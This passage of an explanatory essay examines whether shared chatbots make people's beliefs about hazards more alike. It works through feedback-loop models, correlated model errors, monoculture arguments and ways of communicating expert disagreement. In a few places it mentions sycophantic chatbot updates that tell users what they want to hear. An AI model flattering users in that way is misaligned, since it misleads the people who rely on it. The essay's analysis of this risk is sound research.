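Here N − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's. The left side is the factor by which confidence grows each time it passes from the people to the AI and back. With 100 people and weights of 0.1, this factor is exactly 1. With slightly larger weights, the recycled confidence grows exponentially, while new observations add only a fixed amount each round. Random errors from the early rounds then outweigh everything people learn later. All 15 of the researchers' simulations settled on a false value when the factor was 1.1, but they approached the true value when it was 0.9.

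This follows from the assumptions, but "false" here means only that the final belief is not exactly right. The proof sets no minimum error, and a large group's early observations might average out very close to the truth.

The condition may also be harder to meet than it looks. With a billion users, tiny weights would be enough, but only if the AI gives each additional user the same weight as the last. If the users' combined weight is instead fixed at c, however many there are, each person's weight is c ÷ (N − 1) and the condition becomes c × λ₂ > 1. When all the users together get no more weight than one person would (c = 1), lock-in occurs only if people trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each voice less weight in a larger group. Lock-in would also be less likely if people realized that the AI had learned from them.

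### Simulated and real conversations

In a second test, Qiu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 Nano to play 100 people with opinions from a Reddit debating forum. The four topics included whether population decline is good for the young and how history will judge US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg for not retiring earlier. In every round, the simulated people consulted an apparent expert, also played by GPT-4.1 Nano, which only summarized the group's own opinions. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. In the Ginsburg debate, the average moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9.

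Some convergence was almost inevitable because everyone consulted the same source, the researchers specified how much to trust it, and no new evidence arrived. This setup does not explain why opinions became extreme, since averaging would have left them near 0.5. The drift toward extremes probably comes from the way GPT-4.1 Nano summarizes or revises opinions, and real people may not show it.

The researchers also looked for a loss of variety in real conversations, in what seems to be the only field test so far of whether updates affect many users at once. They used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT models on one website over about a year. They extracted ideas related to morality, politics or religion from the users' messages and measured how varied these ideas were. They could test three dates on which the website switched to a newer version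 of a model. On their main measure, the trend in variety turned downward at each switch. The switches usually came later than OpenAI's own releases, which makes publicity about a release a less likely explanation.

But the test measured what people wrote about, not what they believed. Someone who raises fewer political ideas with a chatbot may hold the same opinions as before and just be using the new version for other work. When the researchers followed the most active 1 percent of users individually, variety fell on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. Over the whole period, variety on the main measure fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in those with GPT-3.5.

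Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. Even if the updates caused them, feedback would be only one possible explanation, because a new version can change how people write for reasons unrelated to its training on their messages. Wright and colleagues also found that the variety of claims rose in models released over three years, which counts against a simple collapse.

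### Why feedback might not make people more alike

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, reached a much less alarming result with different assumptions. In their mathematical model of writing style, each author has a preferred style but writes in a mixture of that style and the AI's. The AI's share of the mixture, λ, measures how far the author conforms.

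If everyone conforms to the AI's style to the same degree, λ, the difference between any two authors shrinks to 1 − λ times the difference between their preferred styles. This is true whether developers leave the AI unchanged or keep retraining it on the authors' writing. Retraining changes only the style the authors cluster around, which gradually shifts from the AI's original style to an average of the authors' preferences.

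Personalization preserves more variety. If a share ρ of each AI's retraining feedback comes from its own user and the rest from everyone, the difference between two authors shrinks only to (1 − λ) ÷ (1 − ρλ) times its original size, and not at all when ρ is 1.

The same arithmetic would apply to beliefs if people kept an independent opinion to return to. The table applies it to the earlier illustration, in which people start with the AI researchers' estimates of existential risk and the AI starts at 10.2 percent. It assumes λ = 0.2 and, in the last row, ρ = 2/3.

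| | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| People's own estimates | 16.2 | 23.0 |
| Shared AI, never retrained | 15.0 | 18.4 |
| Shared AI, retrained on people's estimates | 16.2 | 18.4 |
| Personalized AIs, retrained | 16.2 | 21.2 |

In this example, feedback moves the AI's view of the risk toward the public's instead of entrenching the AI's error among the public. This is an improvement only if the public was closer to the truth.

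The two mathematical models disagree mainly because Thejaswi and colleagues give each simulated author a fixed preference that never weakens, while in the lock-in model recycled confidence can outweigh people's own evidence. Someone who has worried about nuclear power for decades probably resembles the simulated authors, but a person who first hears of a virus from a chatbot has no earlier opinion to return to. Lock-in therefore seems more plausible for new hazards than for old ones.

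People rarely conform equally, however. In the model, those who conform least influence the retrained AI most, because their writing contains more of their own preferences. When Thejaswi and colleagues simulated 100 authors who conformed to different degrees, retraining the shared AI left those authors less varied than keeping it unchanged did.

### Whether several models slow the decline

Rival companies' models might interrupt the loop if each had learned from different text. Hodel and West (2025) tested this in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, using groups of 1, 2, 4 or 16 small models. They split the same total amount of Wikipedia text among the models in each group, trained the models on it, and had them write new text. They then pooled and shuffled each group's output, split it among the group's models as the next training text, and repeated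 this for ten rounds.

The researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. The single model did best at first because it had learned from all the data, but it deteriorated quickly. The group of 16 started badly and improved. Averaged over all ten rounds, groups of four did best, and with larger models the best group size rose to 16. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with real text in each round narrowed the differences but did not change the pattern.

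Using several distinct models therefore seems to slow the decline in quality. Part of the benefit may come from training each model on a smaller amount of bad text, though Hodel and West conclude from further checks that this can't explain all of it. Perplexity also doesn't measure the range of viewpoints. A group of models could predict Wikipedia well and still give everyone the same estimate of a reactor's danger. Commercial models are far larger than those in the study, and their developers can keep using human writing from before chatbots existed.

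### How to detect synchrony

The long-term survey suggested for testing cultivation could also detect synchrony if researchers recorded each chatbot's answers about the same hazards every day. If an update changes an answer, users' beliefs should then shift in the same direction, while non-users' beliefs should not. Comparing the two groups would remove the effect of news that reaches both equally. Comparing beliefs before and after ChatGPT's launch would be a less direct test, because it would measure the effect of chatbots arriving rather than of one changing. No published study appears to have tracked users' and non-users' beliefs about a hazard through an update.

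The effect could be very hard to detect in the average across all users. Suppose an update raises a chatbot's estimate of some risk by 20 points, and w is 0.1. People who read the new answer would then estimate the risk 2 points higher than if they had read the old one. If users ask about the risk once a year on average, only 8 percent would read the new answer within a month, raising the average among all users by 0.16 points. If people's estimates also change for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 10 points, detecting that rise would take roughly 60,000 users and 60,000 non-users.

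Comparing people who read the new answer with people who read the old one would require only about 400 people in each group. The companies could do this most easily, since OpenAI, for example, already tries an update on a small number of users before release and compares the results. If it assigned people to the two versions at random and asked both groups a few questions about risk, it could measure the update's effect directly. The questions should cover how sure people are as well as what they believe, because a sycophantic update might leave the average belief unchanged.

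Outside researchers could run a similar experiment without a company's help. Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for randomly chosen volunteers, who would otherwise use it as usual.

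## When a shared belief is worse than scattered ones

An update or a feedback loop could give millions of people the same belief about a hazard. This is harmful when it makes the group's judgment less accurate than it was while people disagreed, or when it leaves everyone unprepared for the same danger. It does no harm if, for example, everyone in a town comes to believe, correctly, that their drinking water is safe. The harm depends largely on how wrong people were to begin with and how wrong the chatbot is.

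### Why scattered errors cancel

The average of many people's guesses is often more accurate than most of the guesses, an effect that researchers call the wisdom of crowds. One line of algebra explains it:

(error of the average)² = average of people's squared errors − diversity

Diversity here means the variance of the guesses (their standard deviation squared). The formula holds for any group and any numerical question. The table applies it to the five people in the pandemic example, where the true figure is 30 percent.

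| | Before | After a common shift | After a fall in spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of people's squared errors | 200 | 300 | 50 |
| Diversity | 200 | 200 | 50 |
| Squared error of the average | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The common shift doesn't change diversity but makes people's own errors larger, so the average is now 10 points off. In the last column, diversity and people's squared errors have both fallen by 150, so the average is as accurate as before.

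In the formula, diversity helps a group only to the extent that its members can differ without making larger individual errors. If a sixth person joined the original five and guessed 90 percent, the group would become far more diverse, but its average would be 10 points too high.

Errors cancel best when they are independent, meaning that one person's mistake gives no clue to anyone else's. If 100 people each miss by about 20 points and their errors are independent, their average will typically miss by only 2 points (20 ÷ √100). If the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of the average among N people is instead

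20 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ N)

When people's errors have a correlation of 0.25, the average of 100 people's estimates misses by about 10 points, and the average of a million would hardly do better. The average of N people whose errors have correlation ρ is as accurate as the average of N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ) people with independent errors. By that formula, the 100 people are equivalent to about four.

The same problem affects anyone who checks one chatbot's answer against another's. Suppose three chatbots each answer yes-or-no questions about safety correctly 80 percent of the time. If their errors are independent and all three agree, the shared answer is right about 98 percent of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the shared answer is right only 80 percent of the time, and checking the second and third chatbots makes the user more confident but no more accurate.

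### When consulting a chatbot helps the average

Bias is the distance between a group's average belief and the truth. If everyone consults the same chatbot, the averaging formula for beliefs also applies to bias:

new bias = (1 − w) × public's bias + w × chatbot's bias

Suppose the public overestimates a risk by 20 points on average and the chatbot overestimates it by 5. With an advice weight of 0.4, the public's new bias is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 5, or 14 points, so the chatbot's advice moves the public's average closer to the truth even though the advice is wrong. If the public is instead right on average and the chatbot's figure is 5 points too low, the new bias is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × (−5), or −2 points, so the advice makes the average less accurate.

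Individuals may still gain in the second case. If people's beliefs have a standard deviation of 20 points and everyone then reads the same answer, it falls to 12. The table also shows each person's typical error, which combines the bias and the spread.

| | Public biased by 20, chatbot by 5 | Unbiased public, chatbot biased by −5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias of the average, before | 20 | 0 |
| Bias of the average, after | 14 | −2 |
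| Typical error of one person, before | 28 | 20 |
| Typical error of one person, after | 18 | 12 |

In the right-hand column, the typical person's error shrinks by 8 points, while the error of the group's average grows by 2. Nobody in that group has a selfish reason to stop asking the chatbot. The worse average hurts people who rely on the group's combined judgment, such as an official who reads opinion polls or a trader who watches betting odds. A parent deciding about a vaccine acts only on their own belief and is probably better off.

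A weight of 0.4 is higher than most trials suggest. At 0.2, the two biases would be 17 and −1, so both the benefit and the harm would be half as large.

Even a quite inaccurate chatbot can also improve the average. If it errs in the same direction as the public, it improves the average whenever its bias is smaller than the public's. If it errs in the opposite direction, with a weight of 0.4, it improves the average unless its bias is more than four times the public's. Shared chatbots can therefore make the average less accurate mainly where the public is already nearly right, or where the chatbot exaggerates a mistake people already make.

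When the public and the chatbot share the same bias, consulting the chatbot doesn't change the average estimate. If both overestimate a risk by 20 points, people's estimates move closer together but remain 20 points too high on average. An observer might then mistake their agreement for a sign that they know the answer.

### How spread affects who takes precautions

People take precautions based on their own beliefs, so a change in how much those beliefs vary can change how many people act, even if the average belief stays the same. Suppose people leave home before a possible flood if they think the chance of flooding is above 20 percent, and their estimates follow a bell curve with an average of 15 percent. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, 31 percent of people leave, compared with only 16 percent if it is 5 points.

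If the true chance is 15 percent, the narrower spread means fewer people left over a risk they would have considered too small to act on. If it is 30 percent, everyone should have left by their own standard, and the narrower spread roughly halved the number who did. With an average belief of 25 percent, the same narrowing would instead raise the share who leave from 69 to 84 percent. Narrowing the spread leads more people to make the same choice, and whether they leave or stay depends on which side of the threshold the average belief falls.

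Halving the standard deviation requires people to give the chatbot's answer a weight of 0.5. If they gave it a weight of 0.2 and the chatbot answered 15 percent, the standard deviation would fall from 10 points to 8, and the share who leave would fall from 31 to 27 percent. In a city of a million, that is still about 40,000 fewer people leaving.

Shared mistakes also concentrate harm in fewer, larger disasters. Suppose each person in that city has a one in five chance of wrongly dismissing a flood warning. If they make this mistake independently, about 200,000 people stay behind in every flood. If they all depend on one source that fails one time in five, the whole population of a million stays behind in about one flood in five, and everyone leaves in the rest. The average number who stay behind is the same, but a city that can rescue 200,000 people may be unable to rescue a million.

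For some hazards, shared mistakes do less harm than scattered ones. For example, a disease might spread unless at least 90 percent of people are vaccinated. If one person in five independently refuses the vaccine, coverage is always about 80 percent and the disease always spreads. If everyone instead relies on the same source, which fails one time in five, the vaccine stops four outbreaks out of five. Farmers worry about planting a single variety of crop because one disease could destroy the whole harvest, but that comparison fits the flood much better than the vaccine.

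### Whether three models amount to one forecaster

These examples assume values for how wrong the chatbot is and how closely its errors match people's. The most direct attempt to measure both is *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, in which Theodor Spiro gave three models 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. At least 20 people had forecast each event, and the outcomes became known between 2019 and 2025. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old. For each question, each model received some background and gave one probability.

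Spiro measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answered 50 percent would score 0.25. The models scored from 0.161 to 0.183, while the combined forecast of the Metaculus community scored 0.084. On average, all three models overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points.

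Some models had probably seen the outcomes in training. Spiro flagged 154 questions on which all three models were extremely confident and right. Without those questions, the models scored from 0.212 to 0.248, barely better than always answering 50 percent. But this test is too harsh, because removing the questions a forecaster got confidently right would make any forecaster look worse.

The main result is that the models' errors were highly correlated, at 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini, averaging 0.77. Spiro notes that human forecasters' errors usually have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3, and calls the three models "a single oracle with noise". By the usual formula, three such models are equivalent to 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro gives 1.3, which is the formula's result for an unlimited number of such models.

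The correlation between forecasters' errors is much weaker evidence of a monoculture than it appears. When an event happens, forecasts of 45 and 55 percent are both too low, and when it doesn't, both are too high, so forecasters who hedge all err in the same direction. Suppose half of the events happen, and two forecasters who know nothing guess near 50 percent, each varying independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their errors share the outcomes' variance of 0.25, and each forecaster's own variation adds 0.01. The correlation between their errors is therefore 0.25 ÷ 0.26, or 0.96, even though neither forecaster's guess helps predict the other's.

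Two forecasters with some skill can produce Spiro's figures almost exactly without sharing a blind spot, because the difficulty of predicting the future can itself make their errors correlate. If each gives an average of 63 percent to events that happen and 37 percent to events that don't, with independent variation of 20 points around those averages, both will have a Brier score of 0.18 and their errors will have a correlation of 0.77.

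Three models may well be worth only 1.2 for the purpose of averaging, but three independent people with the same modest skill would also be worth 1.2. To test whether the models share mistakes beyond what their modest skill explains, a researcher could take only the events that happened and check whether the models' forecasts still rise and fall together, then do the same for the events that didn't. The forecasts could still move together because some events are harder than others for everyone to foresee, which is the problem Jo and colleagues raised about multiple-choice tests. The human range of 0.1 to 0.3 comes from other research and may not apply to yes-or-no questions. A fair comparison would use individual Metaculus forecasters on the same 568 questions.

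### Whether the models influenced human forecasters

Spiro also looked for signs that Metaculus forecasters had begun to copy language models. For 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022, Spiro checked whether the community's forecast had moved toward those the three models later gave, comparing its last forecast before November with its first after the start of February 2023.

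The community had moved toward the models, with a correlation of 0.20. But both could have been moving toward the truth as more evidence appeared. After Spiro accounted for movement toward the actual outcome, the remaining pull toward the models was 0.023 and not statistically significant (p = 0.36).

That number is in effect the whole community's advice weight, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.027 to 0.073. Taken at face value, the result rules out a weight of 0.2 among these forecasters, but not a small influence. The test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one observed. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would be enough to detect an effect that small, but the study's margin of error implies about 1,300.

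The timing is a more serious limitation. In February 2023, ChatGPT was two months old and none of the three models in the study existed yet, so forecasters can't have read those models' answers. At most, the test could have detected the influence of an early ChatGPT whose opinions resembled those of later models. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and their combined forecast is a median that gives more weight to recent entries, so a few people copying a chatbot would barely change it. The result is therefore weak evidence of what happens when ordinary people ask a current chatbot about a hazard.

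Spiro found no change in the variance of the community's forecasts either. But this was the variance from one question to another. The study did not measure whether different people gave closer answers to the same question, which is what a fall in spread would mean.

In the third part of the study, Spiro compared the people's and the models' biases across five subjects: economics, geopolitics, health, society and technology. Before ChatGPT launched, the people and the models overestimated the chance of "yes" in much the same subjects, with a correlation of 0.87. Both were about 25 points too high on technology. On questions that ended after the launch, the correlation was −0.28, and people's forecasts about technology were 8 points too low.

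Spiro concludes that the models probably learned their biases from people and could make those biases harder to correct, since someone who checks a mistaken belief with a chatbot may find it confirmed. In the bias formula, the chatbot and the public would both be wrong by about 20 points in the same direction, so consulting the chatbot would make people's beliefs more alike but no more accurate.

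This account is plausible, but it rests on only five subjects, some with very few questions. Technology had 16 questions before the launch and 8 after, and health had 6 after. The people's and the models' biases are also measured against the same outcomes, so if an unusual number of those 16 technology questions ended in "no", both groups would look too optimistic about technology. Chance alone could shift both biases by around 12 points. Randomly reshuffling the data also produced changes as large as the drop from 0.87 to −0.28 most of the time (p = 0.92), so the drop can be explained without supposing that forecasters learned to distrust AI.

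### How a better tool can produce a worse result

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan gave the best-known theoretical argument against monoculture in 2021. In their model, two firms hire one person each from the same group of candidates, one firm after the other. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own algorithm or with a more accurate one that both can use. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that in some cases each firm does better with the shared algorithm, whichever one the other firm uses, yet the two would hire better people overall if both used their own.

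An invented example shows how this can happen. Two firms are hiring from three candidates, who are worth 10, 5 and 0 to an employer. Each firm's own algorithm usually ranks them correctly but puts the best candidate last 20 percent of the time, while a shared algorithm makes that mistake 6 percent of the time. If the firms use their own algorithms and err independently, both overlook the best candidate 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If they share the better algorithm, both do so 6 percent of the time. Together, the people they hire are worth 14.6 on average with separate algorithms and 14.4 with the shared one, but if only one firm went back to its own algorithm, it would expect to hire someone worse.

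One person who notices a danger may be enough to warn everyone else. If two engineers inspect a dam independently and each misses a crack 20 percent of the time, both miss it 4 percent of the time. If they both rely on one chatbot that misses it 6 percent of the time, each engineer is more reliable than before, but the chance that both miss the crack rises from 4 to 6 percent.

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, study when several programs trained on the same data will all fail on the same case. If a failure comes from random choices made during training, retraining with different ones can fix it. If the data contain nothing about the case, every program trained on them is likely to fail, however many there are. If a collection is just large enough to contain one example of a rare case on average, there is a 37 percent chance that it contains none. Doubling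 the collection lowers that chance to about 14 percent, and tripling it lowers the chance to 5 percent. Their proofs concern programs that sort cases into two groups, not chatbots, but chatbots would face much the same difficulty with a rare side effect that nobody has written about.

### The critics of the monoculture argument

Raghavan has since criticized the argument. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than many scholars think. They accept that several independent algorithms can outperform a single one of similar quality, but doubt that this settles much in practice.

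Their first reply is that people rarely judge independently even without a shared algorithm. Hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a foreign accent, so separate managers may all reject the same good candidate. This applies at least as well to beliefs about hazards. People shared an exaggerated view of the danger of nuclear reactors long before chatbots existed, so a shared chatbot replaces one set of correlated errors with another.

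Hedden and Raghavan also argue that competition limits the damage. If every firm uses the same algorithm, a firm can profit by finding good candidates whom the algorithm overlooks. They cite a proof that when firms choose freely among shared and independent algorithms, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one they reach, and usually the gap is much smaller. The bound alone is not very reassuring, since it allows a loss of up to half. The argument also applies poorly to public beliefs, because hardly anyone, except perhaps traders and insurers, is rewarded for discovering that the common view of a chemical is wrong.

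Their strongest reply is that a single algorithm could combine the information that many separate ones would have used. In their simulations, firms hired from 1,000 candidates using imperfect estimates of each one's quality. Firms hired the best people when they all used the average of their estimates, slightly worse people when each used its own, and the worst when they all used one estimate that was no better than any firm's own. A chatbot that had learned from the independent judgments of thousands of engineers, doctors and local residents might likewise give a better answer than any of them. Hedden and Raghavan admit that collecting those judgments may be impractical. Collecting independent judgments would also become harder over time if the engineers and doctors consulted the chatbot first.

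Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that monoculture may stop people from discovering that they are wrong. They model a series of people choosing between two options of unknown quality, each picking whichever has done better so far. If the better option has a run of bad luck early on, everyone abandons it and nobody collects the results that would show it is better. When people belong to separate groups that can't see one another's results, each group has its own chance of avoiding the mistake. Over a long enough period, separate groups are more likely to produce the evidence that identifies the better option. In simulations of 1,000 choices, having more groups made failure to identify it less common.

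A shared belief could keep a hazard from being discovered. If every doctor has read that a cleaning product is harmless when it isn't, a doctor who sees a patient with an unexplained cough may not ask whether the patient uses it, and the reports that would reveal the danger may never be written. A few doctors who still distrusted cleaning products would usually be wrong, but they could notice the one that causes harm.

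Hedden and Raghavan think this objection is weaker in practice, because a small number of people who ignore the common recommendation can supply enough evidence for everyone. This is somewhat reassuring about chatbots, since most people seem to move only partway toward a chatbot's answer. But the people who ignore the recommendation help others only if others can see what they find.

Two firms also can't hire the same person full-time, so even firms with identical rankings have to try the second and third candidates on the list, whereas a billion people can hold the same belief. Hedden and Raghavan make a similar point about film awards, where every jury could choose the same actor, though they expect juries to avoid this because audiences would lose interest. They leave areas such as medicine to future research, so their generally favourable conclusion about hiring does not settle the question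 for beliefs about risk.

### The case for converging on expert opinion

Some writers welcome convergence because they expect people to converge on what experts think. The philosopher Dan Williams argued this on his blog, Conspicuous Cognition, in March 2026. He wrote that social media moved power from experts to the public, while language models "shift influence back towards expert opinion". *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes this passage approvingly.

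According to Hvylya, Williams compares chatbots to the "intelligence bureaus" that the American journalist Walter Lippmann proposed more than a century ago. Lippmann argued that the modern world was too large for citizens to understand from experience, and that societies needed these bureaus to gather facts scientifically and explain them. Williams thinks technology companies have built something like this while pursuing profit. He also thinks chatbots have advantages over human experts, because they can answer a person's particular question at once and keep answering a sceptic without becoming impatient or condescending.

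Williams builds on an argument in *Pro-social media*, where the journalist Dylan Matthews distinguishes media that make people's sense of reality diverge, such as the printing press and social media, from media that make it converge, such as network television. He puts language models in the second group because they learn from similar text and, until someone gives them context, behave in much the same way for everyone. In his main example, a federal immigration agent shot a driver in Minneapolis, and users of X asked Grok whether she had been trying to run him over. Grok answered that she had not, which annoyed many conservatives who follow its owner, Elon Musk. The other leading models gave similar answers.

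One incident is weak evidence of a general tendency, but Burn-Murdoch's simulation supports the same conclusion. The argument is strongest for hazards on which experts broadly agree and much of the public is badly wrong, such as the supposed link between vaccines and autism. In such cases, the public resembles the group with a bias of 20 points and the chatbot resembles the one with a bias of 5. If beliefs became less varied, fewer people would hold dangerous misconceptions, and anyone defending the lost diversity would have to show that those misconceptions had some value.

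Matthews is less confident about sycophancy, which could give some users a very different picture of reality from everyone else's. He suspects this affects a minority of people after long conversations, but says he doesn't know.

He also acknowledges that television drew people toward a consensus with serious faults. The three networks' newscasts relied heavily on officials and other established figures. In 1961, CBS dismissed the reporter Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation in the South. A few years later, Smith could have expressed the same opinion without trouble, because the consensus had changed. For a time, television made it harder to hear a view that many now consider obviously right, though it did not keep Americans from changing their minds.

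Williams concedes much of this. According to Hvylya, he warns that expert opinion is "often biased and wrong" and that chatbots may reduce the diversity of views in society. These concessions matter most when experts disagree about a hazard, because there is then no single expert opinion to spread. A chatbot has to choose a side, describe the dispute, or give a figure somewhere in the middle, as most models did when Kauk asked about existential risk from AI.

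A figure in the middle can be accurate on average and still be a bad basis for action. Suppose half of the experts on a hazard put the risk at 2 percent and half at 30 percent, the public divides in the same way, and people take precautions above 20 percent. Half of the public is then protected, but nobody would be if everyone adopted a chatbot's answer of 16 percent. If the true risk is 30 percent, adopting that answer halves the average squared error, from 392 to 196, but the people who were right stop protecting themselves.

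This example assumes that people adopt the answer completely. The alarmed half would fall below the threshold only if they moved more than 70 percent of the way toward the answer, far more than most trials have found. But people facing a new hazard have no earlier belief about it, so they could easily start from 16 percent. New hazards are also where experts are most likely to disagree.

In *Power to the laypeople!*, Page (2026) recalls how, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the French scientist Didier Raoult declared with complete confidence that the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine was a remedy, and answered his critics by pointing to his standing as a doctor and scientist. Large trials later found that the drug did not help hospital patients. A chatbot that deferred to a famous scientist in March 2020 could have spread his error to everyone who asked. A chatbot that reported what the available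 studies had measured could have told them little except that the drug's effect was uncertain, which was correct at the time.

Page expects AI to weaken the authority of experts, while Williams expects it to spread their opinions. Both could be right, because a chatbot may lead people toward the view that most specialists hold while making them less willing to accept any one specialist's word. For vaccines and autism, these two effects would reinforce each other, since the evidence supports the majority view. In the first weeks of an outbreak, specialists may not yet have a majority view, and the chatbot's users would then be relying on a consensus that doesn't exist.

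## Ways to keep a range of risk judgments in view

A chatbot could tell people how much specialists disagree, so that its answer doesn't imply a consensus. People could also consult several models, developers could train models on more varied preferences, and independent bodies could regularly check the models' answers. Researchers have mostly tested how these remedies affect accuracy and trust, and have hardly ever measured whether the remedies preserve differences between people's beliefs.

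### Asking several models

Few people seem to compare answers from different chatbots. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American AI users for *When Should I Trust This?* and found that comparing chatbots was among the least common ways to check an answer. People more often searched online or read the chatbot's sources.

Comparing models helps only if they make different mistakes. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) proves that if all the models in a group are wrong at once on a share β of questions, no method of choosing among their answers can be right more than 1 − β of the time. People may fall well short of that limit because they don't know which model to believe. Even a majority vote fell well short on the questions about Colombian law.

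Asking one model repeatedly is a poor substitute for gathering a range of judgments. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed an exercise in which 53 students asked OpenAI models hard science questions, repeating each question 50 times. On about three-quarters of the questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80 percent of attempts, and 48 percent of those consistent answers were wrong. The questions were unusually difficult and the model is now old, so ordinary users would see far fewer errors, but a model's consistency is still weak evidence that it is right.

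Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested how people use several AI advisers. In their main experiment, 260 people made predictions, such as whether a stranger earned more than $50,000, and could revise them after seeing advice from one, three or five AI advisers. Each adviser was right 70 percent of the time. On income, people with three advisers were right 73.7 percent of the time, compared with 70.6 percent for people with one. Three advisers also improved predictions about dating, but did not clearly improve predictions about reoffending. Five were not significantly better than one on any task.

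People who had started with the right answer about someone's income kept it only 21 percent of the time when all three advisers agreed on a wrong answer, but 60 percent of the time when one adviser dissented.

Tsuchiya and Baba deliberately picked programs that made different mistakes. Chatbots often make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right, but people may not realize this. Consulting three chatbots that agree could lead people to give the shared answer more weight and bring their beliefs closer together. Consulting several chatbots is therefore probably a poor way to keep beliefs varied, though it can catch some errors.

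### Showing sources

Retrieval can widen the range of claims in an answer, but models often reflect English Wikipedia even on local topics. Someone who asks about flooding in their own region might therefore read more claims but no more local ones. Searching in the local language as well as in English might help, though this is a guess.

Sources also let people check an answer. But according to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), experiments have found that citations can increase trust even when they barely support the answer. Only 14 of the 1,000 people Warren and colleagues surveyed said they always verified what a chatbot told them.

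### Reporting how much experts disagree

Suppose someone asks how likely it is that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. One chatbot might answer:

> The risk is probably about 10 percent. The main danger is that people will lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves.

Another might answer:

> Nobody knows, and experts disagree widely. When 1,321 AI researchers answered this question in 2023, at least half said 5 percent or less, but about one in twenty said 70 percent or more. They may disagree about how capable AI will become and whether people can keep control of it. These are opinions, with no past cases to check them against.

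Both answers are invented, though the survey figures in the second are real. Its reasons for disagreement are only examples, and a real chatbot should take them from what researchers have written. The first answer resembles what most models produced when Kauk prompted them.

Readers' beliefs could still converge after they read the second answer. In the earlier illustration, consulting the models cut the standard deviation of people's estimates from 23 points to 18.4. If each reader of the second answer instead moved a fifth of the way toward a randomly chosen researcher's estimate, the standard deviation would fall to 19.0. It would stay near 23 only if readers chose the estimates closest to their own.

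Some readers would probably interpret a range of risk estimates to fit what they already believe. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* describes research in which people's existing beliefs about climate change or gun laws influenced how they interpreted numerical ranges. A range can therefore preserve mistaken beliefs as well as reasonable ones. Its clearer benefit is to show readers that experts disagree, whatever the readers end up believing.

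The answer also has to specify which experts were asked and what the question was. Kauk notes that specialists' estimates of the risk differ by roughly a factor of ten from those of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe there could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, so a chatbot that quoted the percentage without the definition would badly mislead someone who had asked about extinction.

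### How people respond to uncertainty

A developer might worry that people will stop trusting a chatbot that admits uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) describes a spring 2020 study in which 10,519 people in 12 countries read that about 17 percent of people aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Some also read that the range was 10 to 34 percent, and others that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The numerical range slightly lowered trust in the figure but not in the people who produced it. Vague statements of uncertainty could lower both.

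People react differently to ranges. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes studies in which 25 to 49 percent of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20 percent took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. Uncertainty also doesn't always make people less worried. In *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions*, people who read that harm from power lines was likely were no less afraid than people who read that it was established.

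People trust sources less when the sources disagree than when they give the same range. Zhu, Shou and colleagues (2025), in *Conflictive Uncertainty*, had 100 people read predictions from two bloggers, for example about whether a new medicine would work. People rated the bloggers' credibility at 41 out of 100 when both gave a range of 30 to 70 percent, and at 24 when one said 30 percent and the other said 70 percent. In a later experiment, credibility recovered once people learned that the two conflicting sources were doctors.

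None of these experiments used a chatbot, but they suggest that one chatbot reporting a range would keep more trust than two chatbots giving different figures. The second invented answer describes a disagreement among researchers, though, so it could make people trust the researchers less even if they still trusted the chatbot.

Warren and colleagues tested labels on chatbot answers with 5,151 American adults. Each person saw a screenshot of a correct or incorrect answer about gardening, physics or the dose of a medicine. People rated an answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 when it came with a statement of high confidence and 3.62 when the stated confidence was low, which is a small difference. In separate interviews, some people took "confidence" to mean the chance that the whole answer was right, while others took it to mean the share of the answer that was right. A label could be especially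 confusing on a question about risk, where the answer is itself a probability.

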